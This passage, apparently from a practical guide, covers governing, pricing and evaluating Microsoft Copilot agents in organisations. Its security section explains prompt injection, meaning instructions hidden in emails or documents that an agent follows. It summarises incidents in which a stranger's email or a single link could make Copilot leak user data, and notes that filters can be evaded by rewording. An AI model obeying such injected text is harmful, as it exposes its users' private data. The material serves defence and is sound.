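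Some agents join the list without any work by their makers. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that new Copilot Studio agents automatically get an Entra identity. Administrators can then see which connections an agent may use, set conditions for its access and review its sign-ins. Older Copilot Studio agents may be registered differently, so IT should check for them separately.

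Adding agents from other companies takes more work, because an administrator must connect the outside platform, such as Salesforce or Databricks, before Agent 365 can copy its agents into the list. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced functions for finding agents that run on employees' own computers. Asking departments what they use and comparing their answers with the list can reveal agents that IT doesn't know about.

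Every agent also needs a responsible person. Copilot Studio records the agent's owner as its sponsor, who has fewer rights than a full owner of the agent's identity, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. This record is useful only if the sponsor still works at the organization and can explain what the agent does. For an important agent, IT should also ask for a deputy.

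### Limiting what an agent may do

Baeke, who writes about Microsoft's cloud, built an agent with its own mailbox, Teams account and manager. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) explains that the agent's design lists the permissions it requests, such as reading the mail people send it. An administrator must consent before the agent gets any of them. After that, every new agent made from the same design gets the same basic permissions.

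Baeke used Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, and Copilot's own Autopilot may work differently. But with agents built this way, an administrator who approves a permission for one trial may also be approving it for many later agents. It is safer to refuse any permission the first agent doesn't need and grant it later if the work requires it.

For a first trial with the annual report, IT could let the agent read the project's SharePoint site and write only to the manager. IT could also turn off automatic approval of the agent's actions for the first few weeks.

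Some agents need a powerful permission only occasionally, for example to move old project files into an archive once a month. Microsoft has extended Entra's temporary access to agents, so the permission could expire after the job, but this is one of the functions still in preview. Until it is finished, it is safer for a person to do the monthly job. Office Watch recommends trying the preview controls in a separate test tenant.

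Spending limits can stop a runaway agent from producing a large bill, but a cheap action can still be a harmful one.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions. The model may follow an instruction hidden in an email, a document or a web page as though its user had given it.

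Oversharing and prompt injection need different remedies. Correcting permissions reduces what an attacker could obtain through Copilot, but an injected instruction can still make Copilot misuse files the user is allowed to open. The programmer Simon Willison has described the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The annual-report Autopilot could easily have all three, because it reads company files, receives email from the designer and can reply.

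Removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. The agent needs company files to do its job, and blocking all outside email would cut off the designer. But letting the agent write only to the manager takes her just a few minutes a day and blocks the most obvious way for data to leak. She should then be suspicious of any draft that contains information the recipient didn't ask for.

Microsoft also tries to detect the attacks. The Letter Two's *Microsoft Adds Entra Agent ID to Agent 365* (2025) reported a preview of network protection against prompt injection, which covers both approved and unapproved AI apps. Such filters help, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets past them, so administrators should still limit an agent's permissions.

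### Documented Copilot incidents

The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The company showed that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal the recipient's work data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

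In January 2026 the security company Varonis described a flaw, which it called Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. One click on a link could expose personal information that Copilot had access to. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month, and it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The two versions were separate apps then, but personal and work accounts now open in the same app, which is another reason for employees to keep company information out of their personal accounts.

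In two other cases, Microsoft's own controls failed with no attacker involved. In August 2025 the security specialist Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed this, but Korman wrote that the company did not plan to notify customers. Logs from before the fix may therefore have gaps that customers don't know about.

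In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails marked confidential, even where an organisation had set a Purview policy to prevent it. The fault affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft changed the software and said the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already allowed to see. That limits the harm, but companies had set up the policy to keep such emails out of Copilot.

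Microsoft could fix the fault centrally in all four cases, which is an advantage of a cloud service, but customers could have done little to find the faults themselves. Customers can still check some of the controls. After a major update, IT could place a harmless document marked confidential in a test account, ask Copilot about it, and see whether the policy works and whether the request appears in the log.

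### What the records can establish

For agents on supported platforms, Agent 365 can show what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did, which models and tools it used, and whether it succeeded. If the designer complains about receiving the wrong deadline, IT can find out whether Autopilot or the manager sent it and which request led to it.

The record may count an email as a success because the agent sent it at 9:14 and the email system accepted it, even if the deadline in the message is wrong. Someone has to compare the message with the official schedule. Even a complete log can't show whether the agent overlooked a more important task, because a reminder it never sent has no entry.

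On Microsoft's July earnings call, Nadella reported nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, at tens of thousands of companies. That averages roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company, although a few very large customers probably account for many of them. By November the total had passed 50 million. The total counts registered agents, so it doesn't show how many are in regular use or have an owner who supervises them.

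Nadella also said in July that Purview had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports more than 7.6 billion agent activities. The second figure is lower because it counts agents' actions rather than people's uses of Copilot. "Audited" here means that Purview processed the activity for compliance purposes, not that people checked whether the answers were correct.

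#### Reviewing a sample

Since people can't check everything, each agent's owner should check a random sample of its actions against the original documents. If an agent gets 14% of its actions wrong, a random sample of 20 will still contain no errors about one time in twenty. A sample of 100 will miss an error rate of 3% about as often. The owner should also check every action that spent money, sent something outside the company or deleted something, because random sampling will miss most of these.

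IT has different questions to ask, perhaps every three months: whether the agent still has an owner, whether it has used all its permissions, and whether the project is over. The new risk rating in Agent 365 may help IT decide which agents to look at first, but a low security risk doesn't mean an agent's reports are accurate.

### Withdrawing access

An administrator can revoke an agent's access through its Entra identity. Microsoft also announced at Ignite that security teams will have controls for agents on employees' computers, which let them restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps working. IT should learn how to do this during the trial, using a harmless agent, and time how long the agent takes to stop.

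Some access may remain after the first attempt to remove it, because a plugin can have its own sign-in to an outside service and a colleague may have made a copy of the agent. IT can use the owner's list of connections to find where else to check. When an employee leaves, the manager should decide whether to give each of their agents a new owner or shut it down. If nobody claims an agent, IT should remove its access first and can delete it a few weeks later if nobody has missed it.

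If an agent has done damage, IT should save the records before deleting anything. Microsoft warns in its governance post that an agent might accidentally delete content, and has announced a way to rewind such changes. Administrators should test a restore on a copy of a real site that includes work colleagues did after the agent's mistake. If the agent has sent wrong information outside the company, the agent's owner will have to contact the recipients.

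## Working out what it costs

Companies used to pay for Copilot only by the seat, however much each employee used it. Microsoft has kept the seat price for everyday work but now charges separately for most of what agents do. It measures this usage in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*. A company therefore can't budget by headcount alone. In the example below, a firm with 50 seats could pay $1,050 one month and $3,050 the next.

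### What the subscriptions and licences include

| Version | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Free Copilot, personal account | Nothing | Chat, images and file uploads, within limits |
| Microsoft 365 Personal or Family | Part of the subscription | Higher limits and some agents |
| Microsoft 365 Premium | $19.99 a month | Also Researcher |
| Copilot Chat, work account | Part of a Microsoft 365 business subscription | Chat with web search, and limited use of work data and agents |
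| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | $21 per user a month; $18 to $32 across all plans | The paid workplace version, for up to 300 seats |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 per user a month | The paid workplace version for larger organisations |

The $21 and $30 prices come from SAMexpert in July, and the wider range comes from Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (2026). The higher prices in that range probably include Microsoft 365 itself, and the $18 price may be a promotion. SAMexpert also says that lasting discounts are hard to negotiate but that customers can start with a single seat. Schools should check any quote from December, because Microsoft listed a wrong price of $18 for education licences that month (Microsoft, *December 2026 announcements*, 2026).

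Large organisations can also get Copilot in E7, a suite that combines it with Agent 365, Entra security products and everything in the cheaper E5 suite. Millward reported in October that E7 already had millions of paid seats. E7 makes most sense for an organisation that would buy nearly all of those parts anyway. Others may want to compare their E7 quote with the prices of the separate products, and ask whether the quote includes any credits.

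Employees without a paid seat still have Copilot Chat, but in November Microsoft began to limit how much they can use it. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft doesn't publish the limits, which can change during the day, and that administrators can't see or adjust them. Users who reach a limit learn when the feature will be available again and, in most organisations, can request a paid licence.

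The app shows the label "M365 Copilot (Premium)" for work accounts with a paid seat. The label is unrelated to Microsoft 365 Premium, which is a personal subscription. Microsoft had not announced prices for usage-based billing on personal subscriptions when Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot's New Pay-Per-Use Pricing* (2026) appeared in late September.

### Which actions use credits

A seat covers Chat and Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as long as the user leaves the model on Auto. It also covers limited use of models the user chooses. After reaching that limit, the user can return to Auto for free or, if IT allows it, keep the chosen model and pay in credits, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026). The most advanced models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, appear to use credits from the start. A filled credit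 icon at the top right of Chat means the user is spending credits, and typing /cost shows details of the current session.

In Cowork, Auto may pick a cheaper model, but the task still uses credits. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) lists Code, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint as also using credits.

| Action | Microsoft's estimate in credits | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
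| Chat or Office with Auto | None | Nothing |
| Light Cowork task, such as a weekly status update | Up to 300 | Up to $3 |
| Medium Cowork task, such as a briefing, spreadsheet and slides for a meeting | Up to 700 | Up to $7 |
| Heavy Cowork task, such as analysing months of product data | More than 700 | More than $7 |
| Building a program in Cowork | 250 to 1,350 or more | $2.50 to $13.50 or more |
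| Hosting a small team's program for a month | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 cents |
| Hosting a program for a whole large company for a month | 3,000 to 5,000 | $30 to $50 |
| Building a program in Code | No separate estimate | Unknown |
| A day of Autopilot | No estimate | Unknown |

*Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) gives the task estimates, and Microsoft's licensing guidance gives those for programs. The account manager's briefing and slides closely match the medium task, so she should expect to spend up to $7 on them.

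The facilities coordinator's tracker would cost a few dollars to build in Cowork and perhaps 50 cents a month to host. Code may cost a similar amount, but Office Watch complained in September that Microsoft had published no price list for Code or Autopilot. A shared program can use credits even when nobody asks an AI model anything, because Microsoft also charges for hosting.

### Default billing for small businesses

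Most organisations can't spend credits until an administrator creates a spending policy, which sets who may use them and how many. In September Microsoft announced that it would create this policy automatically for new purchases of Microsoft 365 Copilot Business. The change was to start on 2 November for licences bought through resellers, according to Microsoft's *September 2026 announcements* (2026), and on 19 October for those bought directly from Microsoft, according to the notice to administrators in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026).

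Microsoft then postponed the change for resellers' customers twice, first to 1 December and then, in early November, to some time between January and March 2027. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that resellers will get at least 30 days to test the new system before it starts.

Default billing therefore did not begin on 1 December for firms that buy through a reseller. The consultant Heil (2026) writes in *Copilot Spending Policies* that it has applied to direct purchases since 19 October. Office Watch assured readers in September that usage-based billing was off everywhere until IT turned it on, but this is no longer true for direct purchases.

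The automatic policy lets each user spend up to 4,000 credits a month, worth $40. It covers the whole tenant, so a firm that buys one more seat may also let its existing Copilot Business users spend credits. Microsoft leaves an existing policy in place and exempts tenants that already have Microsoft 365 Copilot or E7 licences. The simplest way for a firm to avoid the automatic policy is to create its own before buying seats.

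It is less clear how to turn the charges off afterwards. Millward reports that resellers can set the limit to zero. Heil relays one administrator's report that the admin center rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user, which would still let a firm with 50 users spend $1,000 a month. A firm that wants no usage charges can first try setting the limit to zero and, if that fails, take its users out of the policy or deselect the services that use credits.

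### A firm of 50 users

Suppose a firm buys 50 Copilot Business seats at $21 each, or $1,050 a month. Under the default limit, its employees can use 50 × 4,000 = 200,000 credits, which cost 200,000 × $0.01 = $2,000. The firm would therefore pay at most $3,050 a month for Copilot, on top of its ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription.

| What each employee does | Credits, whole firm | Cost of credits | Total with seats | Total per employee |
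|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only Chat and Office with Auto | 0 | $0 | $1,050 | $21 |
| Gives Cowork one light task a week | 60,000 | $600 | $1,650 | $33 |
| Gives Cowork one medium task a week | 140,000 | $1,400 | $2,450 | $49 |
| Reaches the default limit | 200,000 | $2,000 | $3,050 | $61 |

These figures assume a four-week month and the top of Microsoft's range for each task, which is 300 credits for a light task and 700 for a medium one. At $18 a seat, each total would be $150 lower.

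Microsoft's illustration of what 4,000 credits can buy looks generous. It lists 15 jobs: four rounds of preparing for and following up customer meetings, four inbox clear-outs, four reviews of the sales pipeline, two responses to requests for proposals and one pitch deck. These would average about 267 credits each, which is in the light range. But Microsoft also uses meeting preparation as its example of a medium task, and at 700 credits each, 4,000 would cover only five such tasks.

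Employees are also unlikely to use credits evenly. Chris Regan, who runs the reseller B&R Business Solutions, said some users he never expected to use agents were reaching their quota a week into the month and asking for more (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). Someone who used 4,000 credits in a week would use about 17,000 in a month at the same pace. Ten people like that would cost $1,700, nearly as much as all 50 employees at the default limit. The firm should therefore look at who is asking for more before raising the limit for everyone.

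#### Paying for credits in advance

Once usage is steady, the firm can save money by prepaying. Microsoft sells a pack of 25,000 credits for $200 a month, a 20% discount if the firm uses all of them. Unused credits don't carry over to the next month, so a pack is cheaper than paying as you go only if the firm uses more than 20,000 of its credits. With one light task per employee each week, the firm could buy two packs for $400 and pay $100 for the remaining 10,000 credits, saving $100 a month.

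Microsoft also sells credits a year in advance. The discount is only 5% on the smallest purchase, 300,000 credits, and reaches 20% at 300 million. The annual plan suits a firm whose use rises and falls during the year, since the credits last all year. Paying as you go for the first few months is a better choice for a firm that is just starting, because it doesn't yet know how much it will use.

### Why the cost of a task is hard to predict

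Microsoft divides the cost of a Cowork task into four parts: the model, the cloud service that keeps the agent running, the workplace information the agent draws on, and the tools it uses, for example to send an email. The user sees only the request. If the account manager asks for the same briefing about two customers, the briefing on a customer with ten years of correspondence will probably cost more than the briefing on one who signed last month.

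None of the four parts of the bill depends on whether the result is usable. If Cowork uses an outdated contract and she has to run the task again, she should expect to pay for both attempts. A clear request and the right files in the project can save more money than switching to a cheaper model.

Auto makes the cost harder to predict because it can use fewer credits on easy steps and more on difficult ones. Choosing a fixed model removes that variation, but the cost still depends on how much the agent reads and how many steps it takes.

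For recurring work, a short trial is more informative than Microsoft's estimates, which the company describes as rough. If five briefings use 380, 410, 450, 520 and 900 credits, the average of 532 is a reasonable figure for the budget, but the account manager's limit has to allow for an occasional briefing that uses 900.

Autopilot is harder to budget for because events trigger much of its work. SAMexpert gives a rate of 25 credits each time something triggers an autonomous agent. At that rate, an agent that responded to 20 events on each of 21 working days would use 10,500 credits, or $105, far above the default limit. Autopilot may have a different rate, so this is only an illustration.

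The limit can also cause trouble. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains that users who reach their limit lose access to the metered services until the first of the next month. Microsoft wrote this before it added Autopilot, but if the same rule applies, the communications manager's agent could stop chasing chapters on the 20th, after she has come to rely on it. She should ask IT for an alert well before the limit, and keep enough credits for the weeks before the report goes to print.

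### How an overrun appears in the reports

Administrators track spending on the Cost Management page of the Microsoft 365 admin center. Millward reported that by September the page covered Code and Managed Runtime as well as Cowork. Heil writes that the page's overview refreshes every four hours, and recommends checking it weekly for the first few months.

Suppose the firm of 50 has a limit of 4,000 credits per user and one employee has used 3,900 by the 10th. The overview lists her among the users close to their limit. The more detailed Consumption tab shows her daily use, her number of sessions and which services she used. Dividing her credits by her sessions gives a first clue to the cause. Many sessions that each use few credits suggest a habit, and a few sessions that each use many suggest a large or badly defined task, but IT still has to ask her what she was doing.

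If the policy has a limit, an overrun leads mainly to blocked users and requests for more credits. If it has no limit, work continues after the prepaid credits run out, and the pay-as-you-go charge grows. Administrators can set an email alert for when spending reaches a chosen threshold, and another alert for users who reach 70% of their own limit.

Two settings are worth checking. A new policy automatically includes any metered service that Microsoft adds later, unless the administrator turns this off. Microsoft says a "budget" in its older pay-as-you-go system for Copilot Chat and SharePoint agents sends warnings but does not stop spending. An administrator who has used that system might wrongly assume that every budget is a hard limit, or that none is.

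### The dispute over usage billing

Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, argues that a fixed price should cover everyday work because "when every task has a meter, companies may ration access". Summarising a document costs Microsoft a fairly predictable amount, and a more capable model would hardly improve the result. A long agent task can cost far more. If the seat price had to cover such tasks, the seats of employees who only use Chat would subsidise colleagues who run agents all day.

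That is a good argument for charging separately, but not for turning the charges on by default. Microsoft says the default reduces "billing friction", since customers no longer have to set up an Azure subscription before they can try Cowork. But somebody also had to approve the spending during that set-up. Heil calculates that a firm of 100 users could now spend $4,000 a month without anyone explicitly approving it. In its September announcement to resellers, Microsoft also described early usage as a path to more consumption and further sales.

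Nadella said in October that usage billing ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". This is true only if customers stop paying for tasks that aren't worth the money. Credits measure how much work an agent does, which can be a lot even when the report it produces is useless.

Office Watch calls the change a new way to get money from customers. Resellers, whose own income depends on the outcome, are divided. John Snyder of Net Friends thinks it is "unlikely to be a big deal", because the affected clients already pay for Azure by usage. Regan says his clients' initial shock has faded, and he now earns money by explaining the charges. But Microsoft bills resellers for their customers' usage, so if a customer can't pay for an unexpectedly busy month, the reseller may have to. This risk helps explain why Microsoft gave resellers more time.

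Dawn Sizer of 3rd Element Consulting objects to the hidden limits on Copilot Chat. She wants to see which users are approaching them, so clients can plan for busy days and control their spending. Her complaint is reasonable, since Microsoft already shows paying customers how many credits they have left.

Chris Miller of ATB Technologies sees an advantage in paying by usage, because as many as 80% of a client's users could be wasting their licences. But a firm can't simply replace Copilot seats with credits, because Microsoft requires a paid seat for Cowork. The firm can save money by buying seats only for the employees who need them and leaving the others on Copilot Chat.

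More customers are paying for usage despite the objections. In October Nadella reported that the number of Copilot customers actively using credits had grown by more than 75% in the quarter that ended on 30 September. He gave no starting number, and a company that spent $5 counts as much as one that spent $50,000. The growth came before default billing began, so these customers, or their resellers, had chosen to turn on usage billing. That will be harder to assume about later customers, who will include small firms that started using credits because Microsoft had already set up the billing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects office customers to adopt usage billing more slowly than programmers have.

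## Measuring whether Copilot saves work

A firm that pays for 50 seats and a weekly Cowork task for each employee needs to know how much work Copilot saves to judge whether it gets its money back. The evidence on that comes from trials of very uneven quality. Microsoft's sales figures and usage figures don't measure it, because a company may buy licences that few employees use, and an employee may open Copilot every day without saving any time.

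### Licences and use

Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 20 million paid seats in April 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), and more than 30 million in July. Dividing by the 450 million business customers in Herrera's May article gives a rough share:

- April: 20 million ÷ 450 million = 4.4%
- July: 30 million ÷ 450 million = 6.7%

Both percentages are approximate, because Microsoft rounds down the number of Copilot seats and its total number of business seats grew by 6% in the year to July. In June, The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* still gave an adoption rate of 3%, which was already out of date.

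Microsoft gave no new seat total in October, as Millward noted. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella instead reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. He also said that user satisfaction had risen by nearly 20%, after doubling over the previous three quarters. He gave no starting number for any of these measures.

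Without a seat total, the growth in daily users is hard to interpret. Seats grew by about half between April and July. If they grew at the same rate through October, the average licence holder was no more likely to use Copilot on a given day than before. Nadella also didn't say whether the daily users included people with free versions, many of whom Microsoft had just moved into the same app.

In July he said that customers now reach "high usage" within days instead of months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, so an employee who asks Copilot one question that month may count as active.

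### The NHS figure of 43 minutes a day

On the same July call, Nadella gave one figure for time saved. He said NHS England, which runs England's health service, was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. The trial involved more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations, according to the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, which announced the result in October 2025. The Next Web valued the later contract at roughly £120 million.

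Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* says the 43-minute average came from 86 case studies, not from 30,000 people. It describes a document that the magazine *Private Eye* reported on after a freedom-of-information request. Another passage in the document gives the number of case studies as 69. By this account, the participating organisations had nominated the case studies as success stories, and the staff had estimated their own savings. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot installations, wrote the document.

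The document also lists savings of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month. Four hours a month is about 12 minutes per working day, which Office Watch's headline calls "the real number". That claim is too strong, because Office Watch gives no sign that anyone measured the four hours more carefully than the 43 minutes. The case studies can show that some employees believed they saved a lot of time, but can't establish an average for the NHS.

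The government also said that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, or about 48 minutes for each of 505,000 staff. If they each saved 43 minutes a day, the total would be more than seven million hours a month. The 400,000 hours are much closer to what 30,000 people would save at that rate, so the government may have had a far smaller rollout in mind.

### Other British government trials

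Four other British trials produced lower figures or no daily figure. The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) describes the largest, which covered 12 departments in the last three months of 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) ran a trial from October 2024 to March 2025, and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran a three-month pilot. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* summarises the latest trial at HMRC, the tax authority.

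| Trial | Licences | Who received them | Evidence on time saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | Staff in 12 departments | Users' estimates, with no comparison group | 26 minutes a day |
| DWP | 3,549 | Volunteers and people their colleagues nominated | Surveys of users and non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| HMRC | 3,000 | Staff chosen at random | Users' estimates, adjusted for uneven use and survey bias | About 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day |
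| DBT | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, the rest chosen at random | Diaries, interviews and some observed tasks | Varied by task |

All four relied mainly on what employees reported, though DBT's researchers also watched people do some tasks. Collab365 Spaces makes clear that the HMRC result was self-reported, although Office Watch describes it as "carefully measured". Choosing staff at random prevents the keenest employees from getting all the licences, but it doesn't improve employees' estimates of how long an email would have taken without Copilot.

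Estimates of the time saved are smaller in stricter studies, falling from 43 minutes in selected success stories to 26 in a survey of users, 19 with a comparison group and 12 with random allocation. Differences between the jobs and organisations studied may explain part of this, but buyers should still give more weight to the lower figures.

DWP's result also shows how hard it is to add up people's estimates. The department asked about eight routine tasks and reported an average saving of 19 minutes a day, but it also reported savings of 26 minutes for searching and 25 for writing emails. The 19 minutes can't be the sum of the savings unless Copilot made other tasks slower. If it is the average per task, the eight tasks would add up to about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

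DBT's figures for individual tasks are more useful for deciding where to use Copilot. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* lists savings of 1.3 hours for drafting, 0.8 hours for summarising research and 0.7 hours for meeting notes. Scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that making images also took longer, partly because people made images they would not have attempted without the tool.

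DBT found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, which some news outlets misreported in headlines as a finding that Copilot doesn't raise productivity. The pilot was not well suited to settling that question. People without Copilot said they hadn't noticed their colleagues getting more done, but the researchers interviewed only six people without it.

### A randomised study with measured time

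In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave a Copilot licence to about half of its participants, chosen at random, and kept to that division for six months. The researchers used activity records from Microsoft's own products, rather than workers' memories, to compare the two groups, and to compare each worker's activity with that of the months before the study.

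| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of receiving a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email, per week | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Email outside working hours, per week | 2.2 hours | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, per week | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more | 4 hours more |
| Time in Teams meetings, per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
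| Documents completed, per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

The saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 43 minutes a day, happens to match the NHS figure, but it applies only to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The saving per licence was 1.3 hours a week, or about 16 minutes a day. This figure is better for budgeting, because a company also pays for employees who rarely open Copilot. The 3.6 hours may be too high even for regular users, because the calculation attributes the whole difference between the groups to them. If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

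Many people with a licence used Copilot only occasionally. One in ten never used it, and the median worker used it in 39% of the weeks. The share of licence holders using it each week peaked at 55% when they first got access and was about 37% in the last two months. It averaged 6% at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's employer was a better predictor of use than their industry or earlier work habits. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

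Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms. All the firms wanted to try Copilot early, so their staff may have been unusually willing to use it. But random assignment makes it hard to get a favourable result by choosing who receives Copilot, and the authors reported plainly that meetings had not become shorter. The study is better evidence than any of the British trials, although it covers less of what people do at work.

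The evidence is also old. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and the AI models of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's. The Government Digital Service and DWP trials had ended by March 2025, so DWP's evaluation covers the older product even though it was published in January 2026. The NHS result came out five months before Microsoft first showed Cowork. A current model may well save more time on a draft, but Cowork also produces larger pieces of work, which take longer to check, so the old results don't necessarily apply to it.

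### Why estimates and measurements differ

Suppose the account manager's customer briefing used to take her 90 minutes. With Cowork, she writes the request in 10 minutes and receives a finished document. In a survey, she may say she saved 80 minutes. But if she then spent 30 minutes checking the briefing against the contract and correcting it, she saved only 50 minutes. If she would otherwise have updated last month's briefing in 40 minutes, she saved nothing, because writing the request and checking and correcting the result also took 40 minutes.

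Her answer also depends on which briefings she remembers. She is more likely to remember one that was nearly perfect on the first attempt than three that each needed a few corrections.

Surveys add their own errors. DWP warns that people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply and that some respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. Its licences also went to people who had volunteered or been recommended. When surveyed, 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping their licence, which gave them a reason to describe Copilot favourably.

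Measurements of email time can also mislead. Dillon and colleagues counted it in sessions, which continue until the user has gone 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who glances at an email every ten minutes can therefore appear to spend the whole morning on email. If Copilot leads her to read the same messages in one batch, the recorded time falls by more than the time she spent reading. She has fewer interruptions, but gains less free time than the records suggest. The records also don't measure the quality of the work, because the researchers could not see what anyone wrote.

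### Why less time on email need not raise output

The regular users in that study replied to about as many email conversations as before, in less time. They did not write more documents or take on different responsibilities.

One explanation is that people answer only as many emails as they receive. Dillon and colleagues favour another, that a worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or take over part of someone else's job. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, suggests that if automatic notes make meetings more productive, people may do more of their brainstorming in them instead of going home earlier.

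The account manager might save half an hour a day on email and still not sell more, because her manager decides how many customers she has and the legal department takes a week to approve each contract. To turn the saved time into sales, the company would have to give her more customers or speed up the approvals.

Saved time can be valuable without raising output. The regular users spent about 50 minutes less per week on email outside working hours, which probably benefits them more than it benefits their employer financially. DWP staff said they used the time for project delivery and strategic planning. That may have improved their work in ways that a count of documents would not measure, but DWP's only evidence was what staff reported.

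The effect is just as hard to find in national figures. Dillon and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that widespread use of AI chatbots in Denmark had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

### Running a test in one organisation

An organisation can learn more from its own careful test than from any of these averages. Suppose a company has 40 account managers who each prepare one customer briefing a week. The briefing is a good task to test because it recurs, takes a similar form each time and can be checked. Collab365 Spaces suggests testing meeting follow-up or first drafts of project updates. The annual report would be a poor choice because the company produces only one a year.

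For the first four weeks, all forty account managers work without a paid Copilot licence and record how long each briefing takes. The company then draws lots to choose twenty who receive Copilot immediately. The rest receive it three months later, and the draw is easier to accept because everyone eventually gets it. Letting supervisors choose who goes first would undermine the comparison, because they would probably pick their most enthusiastic people.

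Those who are waiting can keep using the free Copilot Chat. The company then learns what the paid licence adds to the tools its staff already have, which it needs to know before buying. It should compare all twenty people with licences to all twenty without, including any who never open the app. If it compared only keen users with everyone else, the groups would differ in enthusiasm as well as in licences, which the draw was meant to prevent.

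Three months is a sensible length because early enthusiasm fades, as the fall in weekly use from 55% to 37% suggests. During that time, the company should record more than the minutes spent writing:

| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Working time | Count everything from the first search to the finished briefing, but not the time Cowork works alone |
| Checking and correcting | Note these minutes separately, including failed attempts |
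| Errors | A colleague who doesn't know who used Copilot compares dates, prices and quantities with the sources |
| Cost | Add the credits for each briefing to the price of the seat |
| Output | Count something the company cares about, such as quotes sent on time |

Errors should be counted separately from time saved, because an account manager can easily save twenty minutes by not checking Copilot's work. One wrong price quoted to a customer could cost more than a year's licences.

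Even with 40 people, chance can produce a sizeable difference between the groups. If the account managers' average times typically differ by about 30 minutes from the overall average (a standard deviation of 30), then with 20 people in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 30 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 9.5 minutes. The margin of error is roughly twice that, 19 minutes in either direction, so a measured saving of 15 minutes could be due to chance.

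The company can solve much of this problem by using the four weeks of earlier records to calculate how much each person's time changed. This removes the lasting difference between fast and slow writers. If those changes have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the margin shrinks to about 8 minutes. Dillon and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale.

Before the test starts, the company should write down what result would justify the price, because otherwise it will be tempted to find a reason to keep a product it has already paid for and introduced. For example, it could decide to buy licences for everyone if the saving is clearly above the break-even point and serious errors have not increased, and to extend the test if the margin of error includes the break-even point.

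### Calculating the break-even point

The break-even point is the amount of working time each employee must save for Copilot to pay for itself:

**minutes per month = 60 × monthly cost ÷ hourly wage**

An employee who earns $40 an hour and has a $21 seat breaks even by saving 60 × 21 ÷ 40 = 31.5 minutes a month. One medium Cowork task a week raises the monthly cost to $49 and the break-even point to 73.5 minutes. If the account managers used Copilot only for their weekly briefings, each briefing would have to take about 18 minutes less, including checking. With a margin of error of 8 minutes, a measured saving of 30 minutes per briefing would clearly be enough, but a saving of 20 would be inconclusive.

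A company that already has the seats can apply the formula to a single task. A briefing that costs $7 has to save 10.5 minutes to break even. If it saves only five, the account manager should write the briefing with Chat.

The company can replace the wage with the full cost of employing someone, including taxes and pension contributions. This lowers the break-even point, since each hour is worth more. The company should also add training and administration to the monthly cost, which raises the break-even point.

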